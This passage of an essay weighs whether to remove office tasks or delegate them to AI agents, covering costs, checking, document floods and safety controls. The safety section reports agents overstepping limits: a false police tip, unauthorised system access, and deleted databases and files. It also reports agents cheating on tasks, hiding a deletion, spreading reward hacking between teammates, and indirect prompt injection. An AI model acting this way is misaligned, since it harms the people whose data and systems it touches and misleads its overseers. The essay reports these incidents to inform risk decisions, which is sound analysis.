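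This result comes from a model and depends on its assumption about how people search. But Lijo also ran a small experiment in which checking turned out to be unnecessary. One AI model drafted 140 briefs of company financial figures and made no errors. A second model checked every line of 20 of those drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting and reviewing cost 2.2 times as much as having the second model write the brief alone. For narrow tasks with definite answers, some companies may already be paying for checks they don't need.

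### How often agents succeed

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is probably the broadest test of whether agents can finish paid work. It uses 240 projects, mostly collected from freelancers who had already done them for clients, in fields including architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and people then judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

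In October 2025, the best agent's work passed on 2.5% of projects. Many failures were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score had reached 15.8% by July 2026. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company that decided against giving tasks to AI agents because of the 2025 results should reconsider.

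At a 41.3% success rate, somebody still has to redo most of the projects. If the invented company's agent failed that often and clerks rewrote each bad note at $12, the rewriting would add about $7 a note to c, and the agent would cost more than the clerks. Writing a note is surely easier than designing a ring, so this figure is pessimistic for routine office work. But office work isn't solved either. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9%.

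The cost of running an AI agent isn't always negligible for work of this kind. The Center for AI Safety set a spending limit of $150 a project for Claude Fable 5 because a $50 limit would have cut off too many projects. Most projects finished below $150, but that limit isn't far from the $200 that the median client paid a person.

### How long checking takes

Checking a model's work reduces the savings from using it. In *GDPval*, which covers professional tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI estimated that an expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task, at a cost of $361. Reviewing a model's attempt took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert if nobody reviewed its work, but only 1.18 times cheaper if the expert reviewed every attempt and redid those that fell short. Letting the model try repeatedly before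 the expert stepped in raised that figure to 1.63.

Those last two figures are probably too low. The calculation counts an attempt as a success only if graders preferred it to the expert's own work, as they did for 39% of GPT-5's attempts, and it assumes that a failed attempt is useless as a starting point. Lijo recalculated the time saved assuming instead that failed drafts take no time to fix, and got a speedup of about 3.6 times. Even an instant, perfect model couldn't exceed 3.7 times, because the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing its work. GPT-5 is well over a year old, but this limit applies to newer models too.

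The review time is uncertain. Patwardhan and colleagues based it on graders who were comparing deliverables, which may take longer than an ordinary check. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators needed only 11.4 minutes to judge a project that had taken a professional many hours. But they could compare it with a finished professional version, which a company that has just delegated the work wouldn't have.

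Checking an AI agent's work is hard to automate. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, tuned it on older models and then tested it on newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, along with the 3D model it was supposed to show. The model was crude and misshapen, but a judge had to open the 3D file to notice.

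Machine checking also costs money. *Sherlock* (2025) tested several automated verifiers and found that a single one could multiply the cost of a task by as much as 53. That hardly matters if running the agent costs a cent, but it would raise the invented company's cost from 50 cents a note to more than $26. Most organisations seem to rely on people so far. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 86 practitioners with deployed systems and found that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation, though that can mean testing a system as well as checking each output.

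Checkers also check less when they trust the agent. Lijo had an AI reviewer check draft briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told the rate was 3%, it mostly checked nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. Under the times Lijo assigned to checking and to errors, this saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of trouble later. We can't infer from this experiment how people would behave, but a manager who reduces c by checking less should expect p to rise.

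L is an average, so a few very bad errors can account for most of it. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's and rated roughly 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Patwardhan and colleagues left the cost of such mistakes out of their estimated savings. At the invented company, if one error in a thousand cost $100,000, the average loss would rise by about $100 and the threshold by $1.

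### Upkeep

An agent needs maintenance even if its task never changes, because providers retire the models that agents run on. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company with over a dozen products built on language models. Roughly every 12 months, the company has to choose a replacement model, adapt the instructions and test the result for every product that used the old one.

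Whether the cost of maintaining an agent matters depends on volume. One of the company's products handles 5.3 million chats a month. Even if maintaining it cost a million dollars a year (an invented figure), that would be less than two cents a chat. The same yearly maintenance would be hard to justify for an agent that writes a monthly report.

A company can reduce upkeep by using a general-purpose agent instead of building its own, but it will usually pay more per task. *Build or Adopt?* (2026) compared the two for testing in-car screens. The custom agent needed retuning for each new generation of models. General-purpose tools removed most of that work but cost 1.9 to 10.7 times as much to run per task. Their total monthly costs were still 3% to 66% lower, although running costs could dominate for large test sets that a company runs often.

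The people who govern AI agents can easily cost more than the models. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) estimates a yearly budget of €450,222 for running agents across a system of 500 components. Only 7% pays for the models, while 60% pays for two full-time staff to govern the agents, and the rest buys software for logging, security and enforcing rules. These figures are assumptions rather than measurements, and they leave out the cost of building anything. However, a company that shares such staff and software among many tasks could bring F for any one of them well below the $40,000 in the example.

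### Costs that fall on someone else

The person who decides to delegate a task may not have to deal with the errors. Lijo calculates the trade-off for an earlier experiment in which consultants answered a business question that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, consultants took 37.7 minutes and 84.5% got it right. With GPT-4 and a short lesson in using it, they took 26.2 minutes and 60.0% got it right. The time saved was worth it only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took the equivalent of less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time. A consultancy that measured only its own hours would see a 30% saving, while its clients dealt with the extra wrong answers.

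Inside an organisation, delegating a task to AI can benefit the worker and harm the employer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate and how carefully to check, and who cares about effort and partly about success, while the employer cares more about success. In the paper's illustrative set-up, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. With the paper's numbers, a worker who can't spot the AI's mistakes, and for whom the task takes 2.5 units of effort, gains 1.1 units by delegating it, and the employer loses 1.85. The worker in this model isn't lazy or overconfident; delegating is the better choice for someone who loses little from failure.

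L should include all losses, no matter who bears them. Suppose customers bore $100 of the $150 that each bad note costs. If the invented company left out that $100, it would calculate a threshold of $5.50 instead of $6.50. It would then automate notes worth $6, which it should remove when everyone's costs are counted.

Ignoring the effects on other people can also make removal look too attractive. Suppose a note is worth $2 to the company and $8 to the customer, who uses it to claim on a warranty. A company that counted only its own benefit would stop writing notes, even though their combined value of $10 makes them well worth automating. If customers then have to write their own records, the cost of removal, R, should include that work too.

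### Putting a value on the output

v is the hardest number to find. The standard measures of AI's economic value don't help much, because they price work at what it costs to produce. Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied an expert's hours by the median wage for the occupation, and *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses the same method to calculate how much value AI produces per unit of energy. The Remote Labor Index uses the cost of the professional's version as the amount an agent "earned".

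Valuing a task at what people are paid to do it is reasonable for comparing models, and it has some basis in fact for most of the freelance projects, since a client had agreed to pay. But nobody buys a weekly report within a company, so valuing it at the analyst's wages assumes that it was worth writing, which is the question. This method makes a useless task seem more valuable the more work it takes. Each of the invented company's notes would be worth $12 because a clerk costs $12, and automation would beat removal at any threshold below that.

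A better estimate starts with what people do with the output. If one note in 50 saves a $100 visit and the rest go unread, a note is worth about $2. The estimate of v should also include any harm that a check prevents, even if that harm would happen only once in several years.

The company only needs to know whether the value is above or below $6.50. An estimate of $1 to $3 is precise enough to decide, and so is one of $9 to $15. If the company can only narrow the value to between $4 and $9, the wrong choice could cost up to $25,000 a year in either direction, and it would be worth finding out more about who reads the notes before paying for an agent to write them.

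## What happens to a task when AI makes it almost free?

When AI makes a document almost free to produce, people tend to produce more of them, and most of the remaining work falls to whoever has to read them. Some documents also become less useful, because readers used to be able to infer something about the writer from the effort of writing one. A company deciding whether to remove a task or delegate it to AI can therefore choose wrongly if it assumes that the number of outputs and the value of each will stay the same.

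### More documents for the same readers

Suppose a foundation receives 200 grant applications a year. AI then cuts the time needed to write one from 20 hours to one hour, and the number of applications rises to 1,000. The foundation still needs two hours to read each one.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 200 | 1,000 |
| Hours spent writing | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours spent reading | 400 | 2,000 |
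| Total hours | 4,400 | 3,000 |

The total falls by about a third, but the foundation spends five times as long reading. Applicants have little reason to limit their applications, since the foundation does the reading. Above about 1,470 applications, even the total is higher than before. If the foundation still awards 20 grants, the extra applications are useful only when some are better than the ones it would have funded anyway.

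The maintainers of curl, a free program that much other software uses to transfer data, have been in the foundation's position for about two years. From 2019 they paid people who reported security flaws. AI made it easy to send in reports that sounded plausible but were nonsense, and *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), a post by the project's founder Daniel Stenberg, announced that the rewards would stop at the end of January 2026.

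Reports soon fell substantially, according to *curl security moves again* (2026). But the project had moved to a different reporting site at the same time, so Stenberg couldn't tell how much of the fall was due to ending the rewards. In March he moved back to the old site, still without rewards. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that by April, submissions were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, which was already more than double the rate in earlier years.

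The junk reports had almost disappeared, though. About 15% or 16% of reports described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI, and a growing share of the rest described ordinary bugs. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were guessing, or the AI models may have improved. But ending the rewards didn't keep the number of reports down for long.

The maintainers then tried closing the intake entirely for July. According to *What the bliss taught us* (2026), one report arrived that month, at Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. The maintainers went back to reviewing new features and took some holiday. Stenberg expected a backlog when they reopened, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted only seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed low-severity flaw. This trial removal went well, but Stenberg acknowledged that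 it couldn't show whether attackers had found something in July that nobody reported.

The relief was temporary. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, recorded about ten reports a day over a weekend in October and the days after it. He considered dismissing all low-severity reports. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that this wouldn't work, because if curl refuses to register a real vulnerability in the public catalogue, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will register it. Instead, the project began handling minor reports in public so that outsiders could help, and accepted that attackers would see them too.

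Accurate reports still take time to read. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems, but most were trivial, and people had to work through every report to find that out. Stenberg is considering leaving the scheme if the findings stay this minor.

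Reading security reports is a protective task, so curl couldn't stop doing it for good. It could only remove the reward, take a month off, apply a stricter standard and share the reading.

### When the effort was the useful part

An employer has 100 applicants, half of them good. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes effort, and 40 of the good applicants do it but only 10 of the weak ones. If the employer hires at random from those 50, the chance of getting a good worker is 80%. If AI writes a tailored letter for all 100 applicants, the chance falls to 50%, the same as if nobody had written one. Economists call the old letter a *signal*, which conveys information because it is harder for some people to produce than for others.

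In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 small coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in the middle of that period, and the site added its own proposal-writing tool in April 2023.

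The researchers had a language model score each proposal on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job description and understood how complex the work was. If a worker had pasted in an old proposal almost unchanged, they set its scores for tailoring to zero. They also used the site's click records to measure how long many of the workers spent on an application.

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent more time on an application wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to finish the job. Employers seem to have known this. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. After AI writing tools spread, employers paid far less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would finish. Among proposals written with the site's own tool, the more tailored ones had taken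 less effort. The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, which gave employers more to read.

Galdin and Silbert estimated who loses from this by modelling the market before ChatGPT and then simulating it without any written signal. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off, because they hired less able workers but paid them less.

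The 19% comes from a simulation in which proposals become completely uninformative, not from observed hiring on the site. "Ability" is also an estimate, based on workers' prices and the effort they put into proposals rather than a test of how well they code. The actual change looks milder. After ChatGPT's release, employers filled jobs at 97% of the earlier rate and workers completed them at 99% of the earlier rate, although AI may have helped weaker coders finish.

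Other experiments found smaller effects in the same direction. Columbia Business School reports that AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less skilled ones by 4% to 9%. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but didn't lead to more interviews.

An employer could respond by no longer asking for letters, which would save everyone time. But letters helped employers judge workers' ability, which they still need to do. On Freelancer.com, the things employers could see about a worker, such as past ratings, explained only about 3% of the variation in estimated ability. An employer who drops the letter probably needs to replace it with something AI can't easily produce, such as a live conversation or a short paid trial.

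### Prior authorisation

In American health care, *prior authorisation* means that an insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. A clinic sends a form and medical records, the insurer compares them with its policy, and the clinic or patient can appeal against a refusal. Clinics and insurers are both now automating this task.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, counted nearly 53 million of these decisions by Medicare Advantage plans alone in 2024. These are private plans that cover about half of the people in Medicare, the federal programme that mainly insures older Americans. The plans refused about 8% of requests. People appealed against roughly one refusal in nine, and won about four-fifths of those appeals at least in part. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower.

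In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey, doctors reported an average of 39 prior authorisation requests a week, which took them and their staff 13 hours, or about 20 minutes per request. The association campaigns against prior authorisation, so the estimate may be high, but it helps explain why clinics want AI for this work. Doctors already use chatbots to write requests and appeal letters.

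Insurers started automating earlier. A Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay, such as time in a nursing home, had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating its reviews during those years. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show how many refusals the software caused.

Clinics and insurers each have a good reason to automate. A clinic that can write a request in two minutes has less reason to hold back a doubtful one, and an insurer that receives more requests has more reason to let software sort them. Once refusing a request takes little work, insurers' refusals lead to appeals that clinics can also write with little work. Both could report large savings per form while handling many more forms and making no better decisions about who gets treated.

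Medicare's WISeR pilot expands prior authorisation in the traditional, government-run part of Medicare, which has seldom required it. The six-year trial began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It covers a short list of services that officials consider prone to waste, such as skin substitutes for wounds and certain knee operations. Technology companies use AI to review the requests, and a human clinician has to confirm any refusal. Clinics can skip the request, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

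Medicare pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. It adjusts the payment for quality, but a company still generally earns more by refusing more. The invented company in the earlier cost comparison wanted its notes to be right, whereas a reviewing company may profit from a wrong refusal while the patient bears much of the harm.

The alternative is to require approval for fewer services. UnitedHealthcare said in 2023 that it would remove nearly 20% of its prior authorisations. In June 2025 the main insurers' associations announced that their members would cut the number of services that need approval and, by 2027, would answer at least 80% of electronic requests immediately. An insurer could keep the second promise, which is automation, while doing little about the first, which is elimination.

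The obvious approval requirements to drop are those for services that insurers nearly always approve. If an insurer approves 98 of every 100 requests for a scan, clinics spend about 33 hours on forms for every two scans the requirement prevents. The count of two leaves out scans that doctors never request because they expect a refusal or are put off by the form.

Insurers have good evidence that prior authorisation saves money by deterring use. A 2023 study by Zarek Brot-Goldberg, Samantha Burn, Timothy Layton and Boris Vabson drew on Medicare's random assignment of many low-income people to drug plans. It found that requiring approval for a drug cut its use by about 27%. Prior authorisation saved about $96 a year in drug spending per person and cost roughly $10 in paperwork. About half of the people deterred took a related drug instead, and the rest took nothing. The study covers only drugs,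 so the figures may not apply to operations, and lower use doesn't always mean less waste. But it's hard to argue from these numbers that insurers should abolish prior authorisation.

If some of that saving comes from the trouble of applying, AI threatens it just as it threatens the cover letter. A doctor who has to spend 20 minutes on a request will make it only if the treatment seems worth 20 minutes. When a request takes no time, the insurer has to find the doubtful requests itself. The old deterrent was unfair because it also stopped some patients who needed the drug. But it forced doctors to judge whether a request was worth making, and neither side's AI replaces that judgement.

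Medicare can remove the reason for checking some services. Its spending on skin substitutes rose from around $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, in large part because it paid a different price for each product and manufacturers could charge a great deal for new ones. In January 2026, the month WISeR began, Medicare switched to a single rate for most of them and expected spending to fall by almost 90%. If clinics can no longer make a large profit from unnecessary skin substitutes, they should submit far fewer unnecessary requests for an AI system to refuse.

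### Lawsuits from people without lawyers

Society might want more of some documents that AI makes cheap to write, and the best example is the *complaint*, which starts a lawsuit. Many people have a valid claim but can't afford a lawyer, and AI can help them write a complaint.

AI use in court filings is hard to measure. Researchers at Stanford's RegLab found that one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of complaints, depending on its settings. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) describes their alternative. They built a benchmark called PhantomDocket from a set of controls and filings in which judges had found invented citations, which AI had almost certainly produced. They then used a tool called ScoreMix to estimate how many filings resembled the ones with invented citations more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT.

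*Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (Focal News, 2026) reports that the share of complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, that showed signs of AI rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. Among people representing themselves, the share rose from 19% in 2024 to 72%. The results exclude debt collection cases.

People who file invented citations are careless users of AI, so the method may miss filings by people who use AI carefully. The study calls its estimates conservative. The figures also show only how people wrote their complaints, not whether they filed more of them. Someone who would have sued anyway may have used a chatbot instead of going to the library.

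*Pro Se Automation* examined about 4.6 million federal civil cases and found that the share filed by people without lawyers, excluding prisoners, rose from its long-standing level of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The same researchers ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 federal complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026, as reported in The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*.

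AI probably isn't the whole explanation. In Vermont, these filings rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024, when the detector was still flagging only a few per cent of complaints nationally. Nearly all of the growth came from petitions asking judges to order the immigration service to act. People generally file these when the service has kept them waiting for a decision. Faster decisions would therefore remove most of the need for the petitions, while helping judges read them faster would leave the delay in place.

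So far, AI doesn't seem to help people win in court. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found no improvement in win rates, and courts dismissed complaints with signs of AI more often and earlier. But more people can get justice even if the win rate falls. Suppose 100 people sue and 10 win, and then AI enables another 100 to sue and four of them win. The win rate falls from 10% to 7%, but four more people get a remedy. Whether that is worth it depends on how much the other 96 cases burden the court and the defendants, and on whether the delays they cause keep out someone else with a good claim.

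Courts can also use AI to help read documents. Los Angeles Superior Court is testing this in debt cases, and Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that, in preliminary results, people reviewing documents with AI made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time. If the number of documents doubled, though, reviewing them all with AI would still take about a third more time than reviewing the original number without it.

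### When more volume is worth having

More volume is a benefit when the effort of writing was keeping out people with something worth reading, and when the reader can act on every good document. Courts meet the second condition in principle, because one person's valid claim doesn't use up another's. Even curl gained something. If reports double and the share of real vulnerabilities stays the same, the maintainers learn of twice as many flaws. In these cases the sensible response is to pay for more reading, with AI where it's accurate enough, or to fix whatever is producing the claims.

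The case for ending or replacing the task is much stronger when applicants compete for a fixed number of places, or when the document was mainly useful as evidence of effort. Twice as many applications for a coding job still lead to only one hire. In such cases, limiting applications can work better than reading them faster. In 2025, after one researcher had submitted more than 40 grant applications in a single round, the US National Institutes of Health capped applications at six a year for each lead researcher. A cap reduces the reading and also restores some of the lost signal, because a researcher with only six attempts has to choose which ideas to submit.

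## When is removing a task safer than giving it to an AI agent?

Removing a task is safer than giving it to an AI agent when the agent could do more harm than the task prevents. This is nearly always true of a report nobody reads, but usually false of a check on large payments, even if the agent is a mediocre checker. Besides the output mistakes included in the cost comparison, an agent with access to a company's systems can cause largely unrelated damage, such as deleting a database.

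### What safety engineers do first

Safety engineers rank ways of dealing with a hazard from most to least effective in a *hierarchy of controls*. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health uses a version with five levels. The table shows how they apply to a workshop that sprays parts with toxic paint and to an agent that writes the monthly sales report.

| Level | Paint workshop | Sales report |
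|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Use parts that need no paint | Stop the report |
| Substitution | Switch to a water-based paint | Use a fixed script instead of an agent |
| Engineering controls | Install an extractor fan | Let the agent read the database but not change it |
| Administrative controls | Limit each worker's hours of spraying | Write instructions and have a person approve each email |
| Protective equipment | Give workers respirators | Keep backups |

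The higher levels are more dependable mainly because they rely less on how people behave. A respirator, for example, protects only a worker who wears it properly. In places, the levels don't fit software exactly. An automatic backup is more dependable than a respirator, so it arguably belongs at a higher level.

Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, applied the same thinking to the design of chemical plants. In 1974, an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people after pipework failed and hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped. The plant held a lot of cyclohexane because only a small share of it reacted on each pass through the reactors. Better pipework would have made a leak less likely, but Kletz asked why a plant needed to hold so much. "What you don't have, can't leak," he wrote. His approach became known as *inherently safer design*, which means removing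 or shrinking a hazard instead of adding equipment to contain it.

The 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, is an even closer parallel to office work. The chemical that escaped, methyl isocyanate, was an intermediate product that the plant made on the way to its final product and stored for convenience. Offices have intermediate products too, such as a spreadsheet that one department exports so that another can import it.

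If a company stops producing its sales report, it can close the agent's database login, so nobody can steal or misuse that login. The agent's logs no longer hold copies of the sales figures. Nobody has to review the agent's work, and no outside text can mislead the agent. Misleading text is a considerable risk for agents that read emails, web pages or invoices, because an attacker can hide instructions in them, which security researchers call *indirect prompt injection*. The security company Gray Swan tested 13 leading models against more than 272,000 such attacks by 464 people, and its *Latest News* reports that every model was vulnerable.

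A company that keeps the task can still apply Kletz's rule to the agent's access. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes *least functionality*, the principle that a system should have only the capabilities its job requires, in its catalogue of security controls. The agent that writes the sales report needs to read a few tables and email one list of managers, but not to edit sales records or browse the web.

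### What can go wrong when the task stays

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude models that had run commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms and reached restricted data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

*Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model used a police tip form to submit an invented sighting, which the Philadelphia police flagged as spam. The article also reports that Anthropic's agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them.

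The false tip shows why instructions rank low in the hierarchy. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) lists what Anthropic had forbidden: logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. Anthropic had not thought to forbid submitting forms, an instruction that an agent unable to submit them wouldn't have needed. It has since moved up the hierarchy by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

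These cases don't show how often agents misbehave, and the available rates vary greatly depending on the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to someone else's system. All four occurred in hacking tests where Claude ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models and a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

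Four in 481 million is less reassuring than it sounds. The first scan flagged only 9.2 million of the transcripts as suspicious enough to review. An agent with no outside connection can't break into anything outside, so counting transcripts from such agents lowers the rate. Claude also did the second review and may have missed cases. An earlier, narrower search missed one of the four.

Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of a hacking challenge set by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. A company whose agent files invoices should expect a much lower rate.

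Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers tasks closer to office work. It measures how often agents cheat "to complete ordinary tasks", averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The figures are rough because the scenarios cover only 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

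Cheating here includes fooling the scoring system, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, assigned to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The scenarios presumably give agents more opportunities to cheat than normal work does, so the rates may overstate the problem. But the choice of model clearly matters a great deal, and a company can't base it on a single ranking. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's but were among the best at resisting prompt injection.

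Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. These tasks had automatic checks that agents could fool, so the figures may not apply to tasks like writing a sales report. But if something similar happens in companies where agents share their work, each extra delegated task adds some risk to the others.

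In April 2026, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said that an AI agent had deleted three months of his customers' data in nine seconds. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model Claude Opus, among others, while many people online blamed Crane. Both sides could be right, because an agent shouldn't delete customer data unasked and a company shouldn't give an agent the means to do it.

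Removing a task isn't the right remedy when an organisation can't do without it. In October, an AI agent reportedly erased a finished season of a Swedish television show after getting access to the production server (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). A television company can't stop editing its programmes, but it can keep a second copy where the agent can't reach it.

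Most failures are much smaller. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild collects public complaints about agents, and its page *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 of them. An AI classifier rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they don't show how often agents fail, since people seldom post about an agent that worked.

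### What a check is worth

Suppose a company makes 10,000 supplier payments a year, and one of them is a $1 million fraud. A person checks every payment and catches 80% of such frauds. The check is then worth $80 a payment:

1/10,000 × $1,000,000 × 0.8 = $80

Now suppose that an agent would catch only 60%.

| Who checks | Frauds caught | Expected loss from fraud per year |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 80% | $200,000 |
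| An agent | 60% | $400,000 |
| Nobody | 0% | $1,000,000 |

The agent is a worse checker than the person, but dropping the check would cost another $600,000 a year. Removal would be safer than delegation only if the agent caused more than $600,000 of damage a year through its own actions. If a typical accident cost $10,000, that would take more than 60 accidents a year, which somebody would surely notice.

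The answer could change if the agent can also send money, rather than only flag suspicious payments. One wrong transfer might then cost $1 million, and one such loss every 20 months would cancel out the benefit of the check.

The check is easy to undervalue because it almost never finds anything. A manager looking at last month's results will probably see about 800 payments and no fraud, and a short trial without the check would most likely look just as harmless. Stopping the check could also make fraud more common, because employees and suppliers may notice that nobody is checking. If frauds became twice as frequent, the company would lose $200 a payment without the check and $20 with it, so the check would be worth $180 a payment instead of $80.

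It would be a mistake to use the hierarchy of controls as an argument for dropping this check. The hazard is fraud, and the check is a guard against it. Removing the guard leaves the hazard where it was, much as taking away the extractor fan leaves the toxic paint. Elimination in the safety engineer's sense would mean changing how the company pays. Ford did something like this when it stopped accepting invoices, since a supplier can't get paid for a false invoice if Ford doesn't pay on invoices. (A false delivery record could still cause trouble, so Ford needed an honest check at the dock.)

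Trying to remove a real hazard can also shift it elsewhere. A chemical plant that stores less of a dangerous liquid may need more frequent deliveries, which puts more of it on the road. A bank that stops checking transfers could likewise leave its customers to discover fraud themselves.

### Three tasks compared

The same questions give different answers for an unread report, a duplicate data entry and a payment check.

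| Task | What an agent would need | Harm the task prevents | Safest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a sales report nobody reads | Access to sales data, permission to send email | Almost none if the company keeps the sales records | Remove it |
| Typing each order into a second system | Access to both systems, permission to create orders | None, unless someone compares the two entries | Keep one shared record |
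| Checking supplier payments | Access to orders, invoices and bank details | $80 a payment in the example | Keep it |

The report is the simplest case. An agent would probably write it for years without incident, but even a tiny risk is too much when the report has no benefit. The company should keep the sales records so it can recreate an old report if an investigator asks for one.

Entering the same data twice is sometimes a safeguard. Some medical researchers have two people enter the same data separately, then compare the results to find mistakes. But if a clerk types the same order into two systems and nobody compares them, the second entry only creates another chance of a typing error. Replacing two entries with one shared record removes the chance to notice a discrepancy between them, and an error in that record reaches every department that uses it. The shared record is still usually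 safer if someone checks the order when it first arrives, such as by asking the customer to confirm it.

With the payment check, the company still has to choose who does it.

### Are agents safer than tired people?

People often miss things that rarely appear. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling x-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fraud in one payment out of 10,000 is much rarer still, so the 80% catch rate may be too high for a person. An agent checks the last invoice of the week as carefully as the first. If the person catches only half the frauds and the agent catches 60%, the agent is the safer checker.

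This is a good argument for delegating some checks, but an average catch rate doesn't show how the mistakes are distributed. Copies of one agent are more likely than different people to miss the same things, so a fraudster who gets one false invoice past the agent can send 50 more. Software can also repeat an error on a huge scale, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did when it demanded repayments that many welfare recipients didn't owe.

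Having both a person and an AI agent check for fraud may catch no more than the person would alone, because people who trust the agent may look less carefully. If the agent catches 60% of frauds, the person catches 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 92%. But if the person's own catch rate falls to 50%, the pair catches 80%, the same as the person did alone. Tomašev and colleagues treat the number of agents one person can oversee without excessive fatigue as an open question, and it may well be small.

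A company can find out more by adding harmless, known fakes to a sample of past payments and seeing how many the agent and the staff each catch. The test would also show whether they miss the same ones. The fakes should include text written to mislead the agent, since real fraudsters will eventually try that.

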